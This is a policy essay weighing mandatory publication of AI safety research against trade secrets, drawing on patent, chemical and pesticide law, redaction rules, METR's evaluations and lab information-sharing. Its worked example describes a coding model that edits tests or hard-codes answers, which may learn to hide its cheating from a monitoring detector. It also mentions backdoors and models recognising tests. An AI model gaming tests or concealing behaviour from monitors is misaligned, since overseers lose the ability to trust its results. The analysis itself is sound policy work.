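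Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) tested these predictions in *Patent Publication and Innovation* by comparing American patents with their European "twins", patents on the same inventions. The European office published applications after 18 months both before and after the new American law, so if American patents changed and their twins did not, the law was probably responsible. In their 2022 working paper, they used 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003.

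After the change, later inventors cited the American patents 14.7 per cent more often over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29 per cent sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were avoiding work others had already done. Research and development spending rose by 4 per cent at listed companies for which the law brought publication forward by about 16 months more than for others.

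The laureates' fear therefore did not come true, at least for listed companies on average. This is the best evidence against the prediction that companies will stop investing if competitors can read their work. It also fits the argument for a uniform rule, because the companies that had to publish sooner could also read their competitors' applications sooner. But some companies may have lost out despite the average, and the result on spending doesn't cover the small inventors Congress had worried about most. American applicants could also keep their applications secret until the patent was granted if they gave up patent protection abroad.

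This result is hard to apply to AI mainly because the law brought disclosure forward without taking away anyone's patent. Once the office granted a patent, the owner could stop competitors from using the invention and claim reasonable royalties from anyone who had used it since publication. Early publication may even help the owner, because it establishes sooner who was first and so makes the invention easier to profit from (Kadowaki and Nagaoka, *Early Disclosure and Patent Value*, 2024). A lab that published its corrected reward would get credit for being first but would have no right to charge rivals that used it. The patent study is therefore good evidence that inventors can publish protected inventions sooner without much harm, but much weaker evidence about unprotected ones.

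### Chemicals: public findings and private recipes

American chemical law requires companies to disclose safety data but limits what the public sees. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress passed in 1976 and revised in 2016, covers most industrial chemicals. A manufacturer that learns that one of its chemicals may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. Once a company has submitted a health and safety study and put the chemical on the market, it generally cannot keep the study or its underlying data confidential. But this rule does not allow the agency to reveal how the company makes the chemical or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture.

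Suppose a company finds that a new solvent damages the livers of rats. The public can see the doses, the number of animals and the damage, but not the temperature and catalyst that the company uses to make the solvent cheaply. Readers seldom need those manufacturing details to judge the danger. Some states have similar rules. California's Public Resources Code, for example, exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy (Hattingh, 2025, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*).

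The chemical's name is a harder case, and companies have often tried to keep it out of public versions of their studies. A competitor that learns the name of a new substance may be able to work out how to make it, but a toxicity study is much less useful to readers who don't know which substance was tested. AI labs would have the same dispute with a regulator over research on unreleased models, because rivals could learn what was coming from a model's name or size.

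The chemical rule, if applied to the coding study, would make the test and its results public. It would let the company keep the corrected reward secret, because that is part of how the company makes its product. The explanation is harder to classify because it describes both the danger and part of the manufacturing process.

A rule of this kind would answer much of the objection, since rivals gain most from methods, but it would also give up much of what supporters of publication want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI are both methods of making a model, and a lab could have kept either secret under a law modelled on the chemical one. The chemical law also mainly concerns substances that companies sell or must notify to the agency. A rule that copied this limit would not cover the three experimental models in the coding study. The chemical rule shows that regulators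 can separate findings from methods in an industry where the two are usually easy to tell apart, but its existence does not prove that it costs manufacturers nothing.

### Pesticides: paying to rely on a competitor's tests

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first convince the EPA that the product is acceptably safe, and the tests can cost many millions of dollars. A second company selling the same active ingredient would gain little by repeating the animal tests. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act therefore lets the second company rely on the first company's data, under conditions that protect the first company's investment.

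If the active ingredient is new, the first company generally has exclusive use of its data for ten years after approval. A later applicant may then rely on the data without permission, but must offer to pay for anything the first company submitted within the previous 15 years. If the two companies cannot agree on a price, either can take the dispute to binding arbitration. If the later applicant doesn't keep to these terms, the EPA can refuse or cancel its approval.

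The Act does not say how to calculate the payment. Suppose the tests cost $10 million, and a competitor that relies on them starts selling two years sooner, at a profit of $8 million a year. If the companies split the cost equally, the competitor owes $5 million. If it pays for the value of the earlier start, it could owe as much as $16 million. An AI law could more easily base the payment on cost, because a lab has records of what it spent on salaries and computing, whereas a rival can always claim that it gained nothing from a paper. Sharing costs would restore some of the lost return on research but would not compensate a lab for losing its lead.

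The pesticide system works because the second company has to name the data it relies on when it asks for approval. An AI lab that reads about a corrected reward can use it without asking anyone, and its competitors may never find out. A licensing system for AI models, such as the one in the proposed MONITOR Act, would solve part of the problem. If a lab had to show that its safeguards worked before releasing a model, it might cite a rival's published study as evidence, and the law could then require it to pay. But such evidence would be less useful than it is for pesticides, because two companies selling the same active ingredient can use the same toxicity tests, while a study of one company's model is only a rough guide to how another's will behave.

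The Act also makes most safety data on approved pesticides public, with exceptions for manufacturing processes and some other details. Congress worried about foreign competitors here too, so the EPA may not knowingly give the data to a company that sells pesticides abroad unless the owner consents. People who want to inspect the data must declare that they aren't acting for such a company. This may work when people have to request a file, but it would be useless for AI research on a public website, which a Chinese lab could download within minutes. The Act's periods of protection don't suit AI either. A lab with ten years of exclusive use would keep its method private until long after anyone needed it, so protection under an AI law would have to last months, not years.

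### Secrets disclosed under a known rule

The pesticide law led to the main American case on what companies can expect when they give trade secrets to a regulator. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted, and it sued to stop the EPA from disclosing the data or using it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it destroys their value.

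The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that the agency would keep trade secrets confidential, so Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted then and might be entitled to compensation. After Congress changed the law in 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose its data but submitted more anyway in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim for that data. The Court left the law in force and told Monsanto to seek payment for any loss. Hattingh incorrectly writes that the Court struck down part of the law.

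The Court also made a distinction similar to the one between relative loss and exposure. A company loses the value of a trade secret when competitors use disclosed data to improve their own products or get them approved more easily. If sales fall because the data reveals harmful side effects, the company has lost money but not a trade secret, because customers have learned what the product does. An AI company would likewise lose a trade secret if a rival used the corrected reward, but not if customers left for a competitor because of bad headlines.

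An AI publication law would therefore be easier to defend in court if it covered only studies that labs began after it passed, and easier still if labs got something in return, as Monsanto did. American developers don't currently need permission to release a model, so Congress would have to create a licence to offer them a similar bargain. Even then, a court might reject the law. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. Nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court found that they could expect it because American law had traditionally allowed it.

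A rule known in advance makes disclosure fairer to companies, because they can account for it before they invest, but it does not reduce what they lose by disclosing. The Supreme Court assumed that Monsanto would keep a pesticide off the American market if keeping its data secret was worth more than the sales. An AI lab could avoid a publication duty more easily, by canceling the study and continuing to sell its model.

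## What can be cut from a publication before it stops being useful?

A lab that would cancel a study rather than give away its method might still run it if the lab only had to publish the result. The rules in California, New York and Europe already let developers cut commercial secrets from what they publish. Cutting works well when readers can believe the rest without the passages a rival could use, but in safety research readers often need those passages.

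### Who decides what is secret?

The legal definition of a trade secret covers far more than algorithms and model weights. Hattingh also includes research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. Under that definition, a lab could claim secrecy for most of the coding study, including the remedies that failed.

In September 2025 Hattingh reviewed transparency bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois and found that all four let the developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets. None included a procedure for contesting a redaction. The developer had to describe and justify each one, but only as far as it could without revealing the secret. In New York, Michigan and Illinois, the attorney general could request the full text, but the bills did not say what should happen next. The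 Michigan and Illinois bills also required yearly outside audits, though Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to challenge redactions.

Companies might abuse a rule that lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish. Often only a court case settles whether something is a trade secret, and until then a company can withhold a passage on a weak claim. But even a company that applied the rule honestly could leave the public with very little. Hattingh imagines a new and efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from the basic idea alone. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, and readers would learn only that the model had passed some test.

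Hattingh proposed two changes. The first, a public-interest exception, would stop a developer from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold the information if publication would endanger public safety or national security, and a law could explicitly protect some items, such as model weights. The second, official review, would require the developer to send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the information, and would then publish an updated version. American rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges, and members of the public can petition for one.

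Review would do little harm to an honest company, which would lose only the claims it could not justify. The exception would do more harm, because it would apply when a genuine trade secret is also essential to understanding a danger. The inventor of the efficient test, for example, might have to reveal it to rivals. Hattingh still considers the exception the more important change, partly because of the *Monsanto* ruling. If the first AI laws lead companies to expect secrecy, later legislatures may have to compensate them for taking it away.

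The final rules answer these criticisms unevenly. Europe has gone furthest towards official review, since the AI Office receives the full report on a model and can compare it with the public summary. California's officials have much less to compare because they receive only summaries of some risk assessments. After both American governors had signed, Hattingh (2026) noted in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly exempt trade secrets, and repeated that this creates problems of its own. In Hattingh's view, then, the enacted laws are still open to the main complaint, that they put secrecy ahead of the public's need to know when the two conflict.

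Another Californian law, AB 2013, has no exemption for trade secrets, and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) is trying to overturn it. Since 1 January 2026 the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its scale and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak. Hattingh doubted that such a general summary would reveal a secret, because a company can say that it filters its data without saying how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already complied. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI asked the Ninth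 Circuit appeals court on 18 November to reverse that decision, and the court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that the appeal could undermine other disclosure laws.

### Different versions for different readers

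A redacted document gives every reader the same text. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels, which a lab can apply to different parts of one study:

- Level 0: the public gets the code, the testing procedure, the overall results and, where the law permits, the data.
- Level 1: the public version leaves out capability-related prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and the lab records its reasons.
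- Level 2: vetted outsiders receive the sensitive material on agreed terms.
- Level 3: the lab announces that it is holding something back and why, and releases it once the risk has fallen or safeguards exist.

Drug companies publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. Navaie wants AI labs to follow this model, publishing the equivalent evidence but not necessarily the implementation.

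The ladder has a stricter procedure than the American bills. A committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to approve each restriction. The members would record on a form who could misuse the material, how likely and harmful that would be, whether a milder measure would be enough, which level they chose, and when they would reconsider. They would also sign a public log. Anyone could contest the restriction, and a second committee, with at least half its members new, would then review it.

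Navaie intends the ladder to protect commercial secrets as well as dangerous information, but the form covers only misuse. A committee deciding whether to restrict the corrected reward from the coding study could not describe a plausible attacker. Since an incomplete form is a reason to refuse a restriction, the committee might have to order full publication. A legislator who wanted to use the procedure for trade secrets would have to add a question about competition, such as how many months rivals would need to find the method themselves. The outside expert would then have to know enough about other labs to recognise an exaggerated answer.

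Outsiders lose some ability to check the research at every level above the first. How much this matters depends on whether they would have checked it. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it. But if the pattern holds, giving the material to three researchers who have agreed to test it may be more useful than putting it on a website.

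In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose "differential disclosure", in which the subject of the information determines who receives it. Only the government learns about a model's architecture, data, computing power and training techniques. Information about risks, harms and safeguards also goes to other developers and independent experts. An incident report, for example, would describe the dangerous use but not how the lab had built the model. Developers must contribute information to receive any, which would shut out a free-riding competitor like lab C. Reports that might damage a lab's reputation could go to competitors without its name, although readers might guess which lab it was from the kind of test.

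The framework protects product secrets but not safety methods. Competitors would receive a detailed explanation of alignment techniques, so every participating rival would have received the details of both human feedback and constitutional AI. Kolt and colleagues admit that an advanced alignment technique is a capability as well as a safeguard, and they leave open who should receive it. Their biology example has the same problem. Only the government receives the list of biology papers used in training, but both the government and competitors receive the decisions about which dangerous papers to include or leave out. The framework also gives the general public nothing beyond what developers already release, so journalists and most academics would have to rely on the chosen experts.

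### Publishing later

An embargo lets everyone read the whole study eventually. Navaie's fourth level is a kind of embargo that ends when a risk has fallen rather than on a fixed date. That suits dangerous information better than commercial secrets, because a lab can always argue that its method still has commercial value. A law meant to protect competition would need to set a fixed period, starting from an event the lab can't easily postpone, such as the last experiment or the first use of the method in a product. The period shouldn't start when the report is finished, because a team can leave a report unfinished for years.

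The loss estimate suggests that the embargo should be short. In the starting case, where rivals needed six months to find the method, a three-month embargo would cut the loss from $15 million to $7.5 million, and a six-month embargo would remove it. Extending the embargo to a year would make everyone else wait another six months without saving the lab any more money, because its rivals would already have found the method.

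Delay does more harm to warnings than to methods. Labs release new models every few months, so a report on a flaw in the current model might appear only after customers had moved to the next one. Users would have been exposed without warning, and outside researchers could no longer influence how people used the model. Announcing that a study exists would help both groups a little, but it might also help competitors, as bare news of a failed drug did in Krieger's study. A public notice would therefore have to be vague, such as "The lab has delayed a study of coding models until June for commercial reasons."

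### Publishing results from a smaller model

A lab could also publish research on a smaller relative of its product. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the law to require any lab that releases a frontier model to release an "analog" of it one to three months later. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters. The lab would train it on the same data and then distil the larger model into it, and anyone could download and study it. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, three-quarters of it for the initial training. A duty to publish research could let the lab repeat a study on the analog and publish that version in full.

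Publishing results from a smaller analog would hide many details of the product. A rival who read about an analog with 8 billion parameters could infer only that the original had between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion. But it would not hide a method that works at both sizes. If the corrected reward makes a small model report its bugs, a competitor can read about the method and try it on a large model.

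The weights might help competitors too. Five per cent of a trillion parameters is 50 billion, enough for a useful product, and the publisher would already have done the distillation. Upadhyay and colleagues rely on the size limit to stop analogs from competing with the originals. They add that Meta reported that its revenue from selling access to its models did not measurably fall after it released LLaMA openly. This is weak evidence about companies like Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

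Outsiders could not be sure that a result from an analog also held for the model people actually use. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers disabled a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters by adjusting its internal activity. Transferred to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the adjustment cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. In other work, adjustments carried over from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original, a much wider gap than in either experiment. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. The ability to recognise a test may be an example, and an analog that lacked it could make the original look safer than it was.

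### Is there anything labs could publish at no cost?

Bommasani and colleagues think the conflict between transparency and trade secrets is less pressing than companies suggest. They "strongly believe" that the AI industry has not reached the Pareto frontier, the point beyond which more transparency would weaken companies' competitive position. They therefore think companies can become much more transparent with little or no competitive harm. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and can give the most sensitive parts to officials in confidence. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks.

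The low score shows that companies disclose little, but not that they could disclose more without putting themselves at a competitive disadvantage. A company might score 31 per cent because disclosing the other 69 per cent would help its competitors. The argument for more disclosure is more convincing for information of little use to a rival, such as test results for a released model, the rules for approving a release, and demonstrations that a safeguard fails. Legislators could require all of this without first settling the dispute over trade secrets.

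A publication cannot omit the method when readers need it to judge the evidence. Anthropic could have announced in 2022 that it had trained a harmless model with the help of an AI judge, and kept the principles and the procedure secret. Outsiders could have tested whether the model was harmless, but not whether a few written principles can replace thousands of human labels, which was the more important claim for the future supervision of AI. For the same reason, the conference checklist that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed would include training details.

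### Sorting one study

Most studies contain some parts that a lab can publish freely and others that it can't. Imagine that a lab's coding model cheats on 200 of 1,000 programming tasks, or 20 per cent. Sometimes it edits the tests that check its program, and sometimes it writes a program that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The safety team changes the last stage of training, and the model then cheats on 40 tasks, or 4 per cent. The lab might sort its internal report like this:

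| Decision | Contents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | Half of the tasks, the definition of cheating, both rates, any effect on the model's other abilities, a few excerpts of its reasoning | Users can judge the product, and other labs can test their own models |
| Publish after six months | A description of the training change, and the remedies that failed | These would help rivals most while the method is new |
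| Show to vetted researchers | The model before and after the change, the training code, all the reasoning traces, the other half of the tasks | They can check the result without giving rivals a training set |
| Withhold | The mixture of training data, the computing budget, customers' data, plans for unreleased models | Readers hardly need these to judge the finding |

The lab keeps half of the tasks private because developers may train later models on the public half, deliberately or by accident. Those models would then do well on the public tasks without having become more honest.

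The 4 per cent figure is the hardest item to publish without the method. During training, the lab may have penalised the model whenever an automatic detector caught it cheating. If the lab then used the same detector to measure the improvement, the model may only have learned to cheat in ways that the detector misses. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI research that found a similar danger, in which models may learn to hide their intentions when developers monitor their reasoning during training. A reader who doesn't know how the training changed can't tell whether the change reduced the cheating or only hid it.

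The lab can reduce this doubt immediately by stating whether it used the same detector for training and testing, which reveals little to competitors. Vetted researchers can then look for hidden cheating by running both versions of the model on the private tasks. The public would still have to trust those researchers for six months, and after that about anything that depends on the code.

To estimate what the sorting saves, assume that exclusive use of the training change is worth $5 million a month and that rivals would need eight months to find it. Publishing the entire report at once would give rivals everything they need and cost the lab $5 million × 8 = $40 million. Suppose that the material in the first row conveys 10 per cent of what rivals need, the second row 50 per cent, and the last two rows together 40 per cent.

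| Part of the report | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Published now | $5 million × 8 months × 10% | $4 million |
| Published after six months | $5 million × 2 months × 50% | $5 million |
| Never published | Rivals do not see it | $0 |

The lab loses $9 million instead of $40 million. Delaying the second row saves $15 million, because publishing it immediately would have cost $20 million. Keeping the last two rows from rivals saves the other $16 million, if none of the vetted researchers leaks them.

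These savings depend on the bare result revealing little to rivals. If the news that a training change works lets rivals find it in four months instead of eight, they will have it before the lab publishes the description. The lab then loses four months of exclusive use, worth $20 million, and the embargo on the description protects nothing. The lab could try to avoid this by publishing only the 20 per cent figure at first. But customers would then think the current product cheated five times as often as it does, and the lab would get bad publicity for a problem it had largely fixed.

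The delay also harms everybody else. If rivals' models cheat just as often and handle a million such tasks a month, six months without the training change could mean as many as 960,000 extra cases of cheating. The delay saves the publisher $15 million, or about $16 for each of those cases. A fake solution in a hobbyist's game may do less than $16 of damage, but one in a hospital's software could do far more. A regulator who expected serious harm could shorten the embargo to two months, which would still save the lab $5 million and give rivals the description four months sooner.

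## Could confidential sharing replace publication?

Even with a long embargo, rivals can eventually read the method. A lab could keep it from them permanently by showing the study only to people who promise secrecy, such as outside evaluators, who then tell the public their conclusions, or safety researchers at other labs. Labs already use both channels. Evaluators see far more than any lab would publish, but their readers have to trust much of what they report. Private exchange between labs could spread a safety method among participating labs without helping the rest, though there is little evidence that labs share methods this way.

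### METR's pilot with four companies

METR, the nonprofit where Ajeya Cotra works, ran the most ambitious trial of the first channel in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, describes the terms:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning traces, and answered questions about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.
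2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report about all four. The companies saw a draft a week early but had no right to approve it.

Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval, so the last step made it more independent. The companies also shared material that would be valuable to a rival, including raw traces from an unreleased model. OpenAI hid the same kind of traces from o1's users.

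The questionnaire worked well for narrow questions. METR asked whether any company's models reasoned in "neuralese" instead of English, and Cotra reports that all four said no. The answer told readers something important, and no company lost anything by giving it. But the secrecy that Cotra complained of made the analysis worse. METR could consult a wider group of peers only after the companies finished their redactions, and those peers raised many points that its own small team had missed.

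METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Readers of a redacted system card usually get less assurance than this. But METR alone judged what was important, and it admits that the companies cut some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Any company could also have left the pilot without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the release of its information. In the example of the five labs with safety scores, the lab with the worst score could have joined, seen its draft and withdrawn, and customers could not have held its silence against it.

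METR depends on the companies' goodwill and says this affected its work. It challenged few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader said the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's choices protected the companies well from exposure, since no headline could single one out, but they also meant that customers could not use the report to choose between the four.

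### The dispute over evaluators' right to publish

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had privately been asking for significant control over what evaluators published, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take them to rivals. Both still wanted strict control on 5 October, according to Stan's summary of the story, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

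Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while new firms needed it to review and approve their reports until they understood how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed confidential details and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Neither reply really contradicts the story, since the right to approve a new firm's report gives a company a lot of control. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which labs let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some labs have already accepted more risk than Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to take.

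The negotiators discussed two precautions against leaks. Lab employees could watch the evaluators at work, though this might discourage staff from speaking frankly. An evaluator embedded at one lab could also be barred from working at another at the same time, but this would make it harder for one person to compare labs, which is a large part of what an experienced evaluator can offer.

The likely loss from leaks is fairly small, though the fear of them is reasonable. In the study of the cheating model, the unpublished parts were worth $36 million if rivals needed eight months to find the training change. A 5 per cent chance that an evaluator would take everything to a rival on the first day would therefore mean an expected loss of $1.8 million. A contract that barred evaluators from joining a competitor for eight months would remove much of that loss.

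Redaction is a harder problem. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The training change in the study of the cheating model is an example of this overlap.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company prefers this to publishing everything because some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Evaluators can see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoning. Anthropic also pointed to the White House accord, in which the signatories pledged to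 work with independent external auditors or evaluators, though such a pledge does not settle what the evaluators may publish.

The detailed terms are more favourable to METR than the pilot's were. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but can't reveal what was removed.

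These terms bind only one company and one evaluator. When Anthropic hired Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says there is no settled way to pay for the work. Another lab could therefore announce embedded evaluators, keep a veto over their reports, and still claim to have honoured the accord.

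### Deeper access and heavier cuts

METR's next publications on Anthropic tested the arrangement, though the first still fell under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of one document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

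On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which the company had shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

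That is the competitive disadvantage objection, applied by Anthropic, the company with the best grade for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic's formal powers do not explain the difference between the two publications, because it had a veto in October and did not use it. The first reviewers had probably seen little that a rival could use. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that matters to both the public and competitors, so better access can lead to a report with more omissions.

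METR also says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, whereas the announcement three weeks earlier had listed only narrow categories. The two sides may have agreed separate terms for this project, but a reader of the announcement would have expected a fuller report.

METR reduced the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the argument relies on hidden evidence. But much of that hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Outside opinions are most useful in this situation, but outsiders could not offer any without seeing the evidence.

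Confidential assessment did produce a public disagreement. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. A company with complete control over its evaluator would be unlikely to welcome the second judgement, and outsiders could not have reached it from published documents alone.

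### Exchanges between labs

Labs can also share their research directly with each other, without an evaluator. Under a public rule, labs A and B each gained 3 from the other but lost 4 to lab C, which read their work without publishing its own, so each ended up with −1. If A and B exchange their work privately, each loses 6 in lead and gains 7 by reading the other's work. Neither earns the 2 in reputation that publication brings, so each ends up with 1, and C gets nothing. In principle, keeping the work from outsiders can therefore make sharing worthwhile for labs that would refuse to publish, but A and B must still trust each other to hand over their important results.

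Such exchanges mainly take place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in early 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. A method of bypassing a model's safeguards would clearly qualify. The coding study's warning might count as information about a vulnerability, but its corrected reward is a training method, which none of the three subjects obviously covers.

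Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the forum to exchange information about Chinese attempts to distil their models. Rivals share this kind of information most willingly, because each company gains if the others block a distiller and none has to reveal how it trains its models. If they exchanged safety methods, they would lose part of their lead over each other, so their cooperation on distillation is weak evidence that they would share those methods.

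In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models. Each company loosened some safeguards for the other's testers, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, while o3 behaved well by comparison. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for invented facts, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

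When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, neither had to disclose a training method, and each had a good reason to look hard for the other's faults. Tests like these also limit what a company reveals to its rivals. But they cover only released models and reveal little about why a model misbehaves. The two companies also remained competitors. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that the team had broken Anthropic's ban on using the model to build competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests.

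### Antitrust law

Competitors who exchange information privately also risk breaking competition law. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two labs that tell each other about a flaw in their models are unlikely to harm customers. But if they also discuss launch dates, prices or how much computing power each has, they could use the information to compete less. Safety talks can easily drift towards these subjects, because a lab that warns a rival about a dangerous capability may reveal when its next model is due.

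An agreement to act on shared findings is even riskier. If three labs learned that a training method made models deceptive and agreed to delay their next releases, a court might see an agreement to restrict output. Felstead discusses this risk, as well as the risks that labs might divide up markets and that sharing information for safety might weaken competition. American regulators added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Bloomberg reported that this kind of uncertainty also limited what the labs told each other about distillation.

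Felstead proposes legislation and regulation to give labs clearer law and safe harbours, which are defined kinds of cooperation that the authorities will not treat as illegal. Existing American law offers some models. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but private parties can still sue. Companies that register a joint research venture face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose a case. A law written for AI could go further and protect the exchange of test results, incident reports and safeguards, but not of prices or release dates.

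Such a law would need careful limits, because labs could use safety as an excuse to form a cartel. An official observer at the meetings, or a record that regulators could inspect, would help. Mandatory publication would be simpler for the labs in this respect, because it avoids most of the difficulty. A lab that publishes because a statute requires it has made no agreement with its competitors, and customers can read the paper too.

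### Cotra's case for public evidence

In September 2026, before the dispute over publication rights became public, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Much of the discussion at the time was about having outsiders verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may have learned only to pass it. She thinks the field lacks detailed evidence about the risk and how companies handle it.

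Cotra gives three reasons for making that evidence public. Labs learn from each other mainly through public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it very hard to share details privately with a competitor. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports for practical help with alignment training and monitoring, but that these documents rarely go into enough detail. She also says that people have tried to share evidence privately between labs and found it very difficult.

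Her second reason is that scientists outside the companies can't contribute much to safety standards while the companies know so much more than they do. These scientists might strike a different balance between safety and speed, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than a lab's employees from faster progress. Her third reason is that readers need evidence to judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly or incompetent evaluator and few people will notice.

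Cotra works for an evaluator, METR, and has a professional interest in how evaluations are done, but publishing the evidence would make METR's own mistakes easier to find. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, agrees that access is not enough and said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders can repeat a test only if someone publishes how it works.

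The first reason is a weaker answer to the objection than the other two. Cotra wants labs to describe their safety work in enough detail for competitors to replicate it on their own systems. She counts this spillover as a benefit, but it is what objectors complain about. The two views conflict mainly over methods that also improve a product, such as the corrected reward. The other two reasons depend much less on revealing methods. Outsiders could check much of an evaluator's reasoning from test designs, rates of misbehaviour and excerpts from traces.

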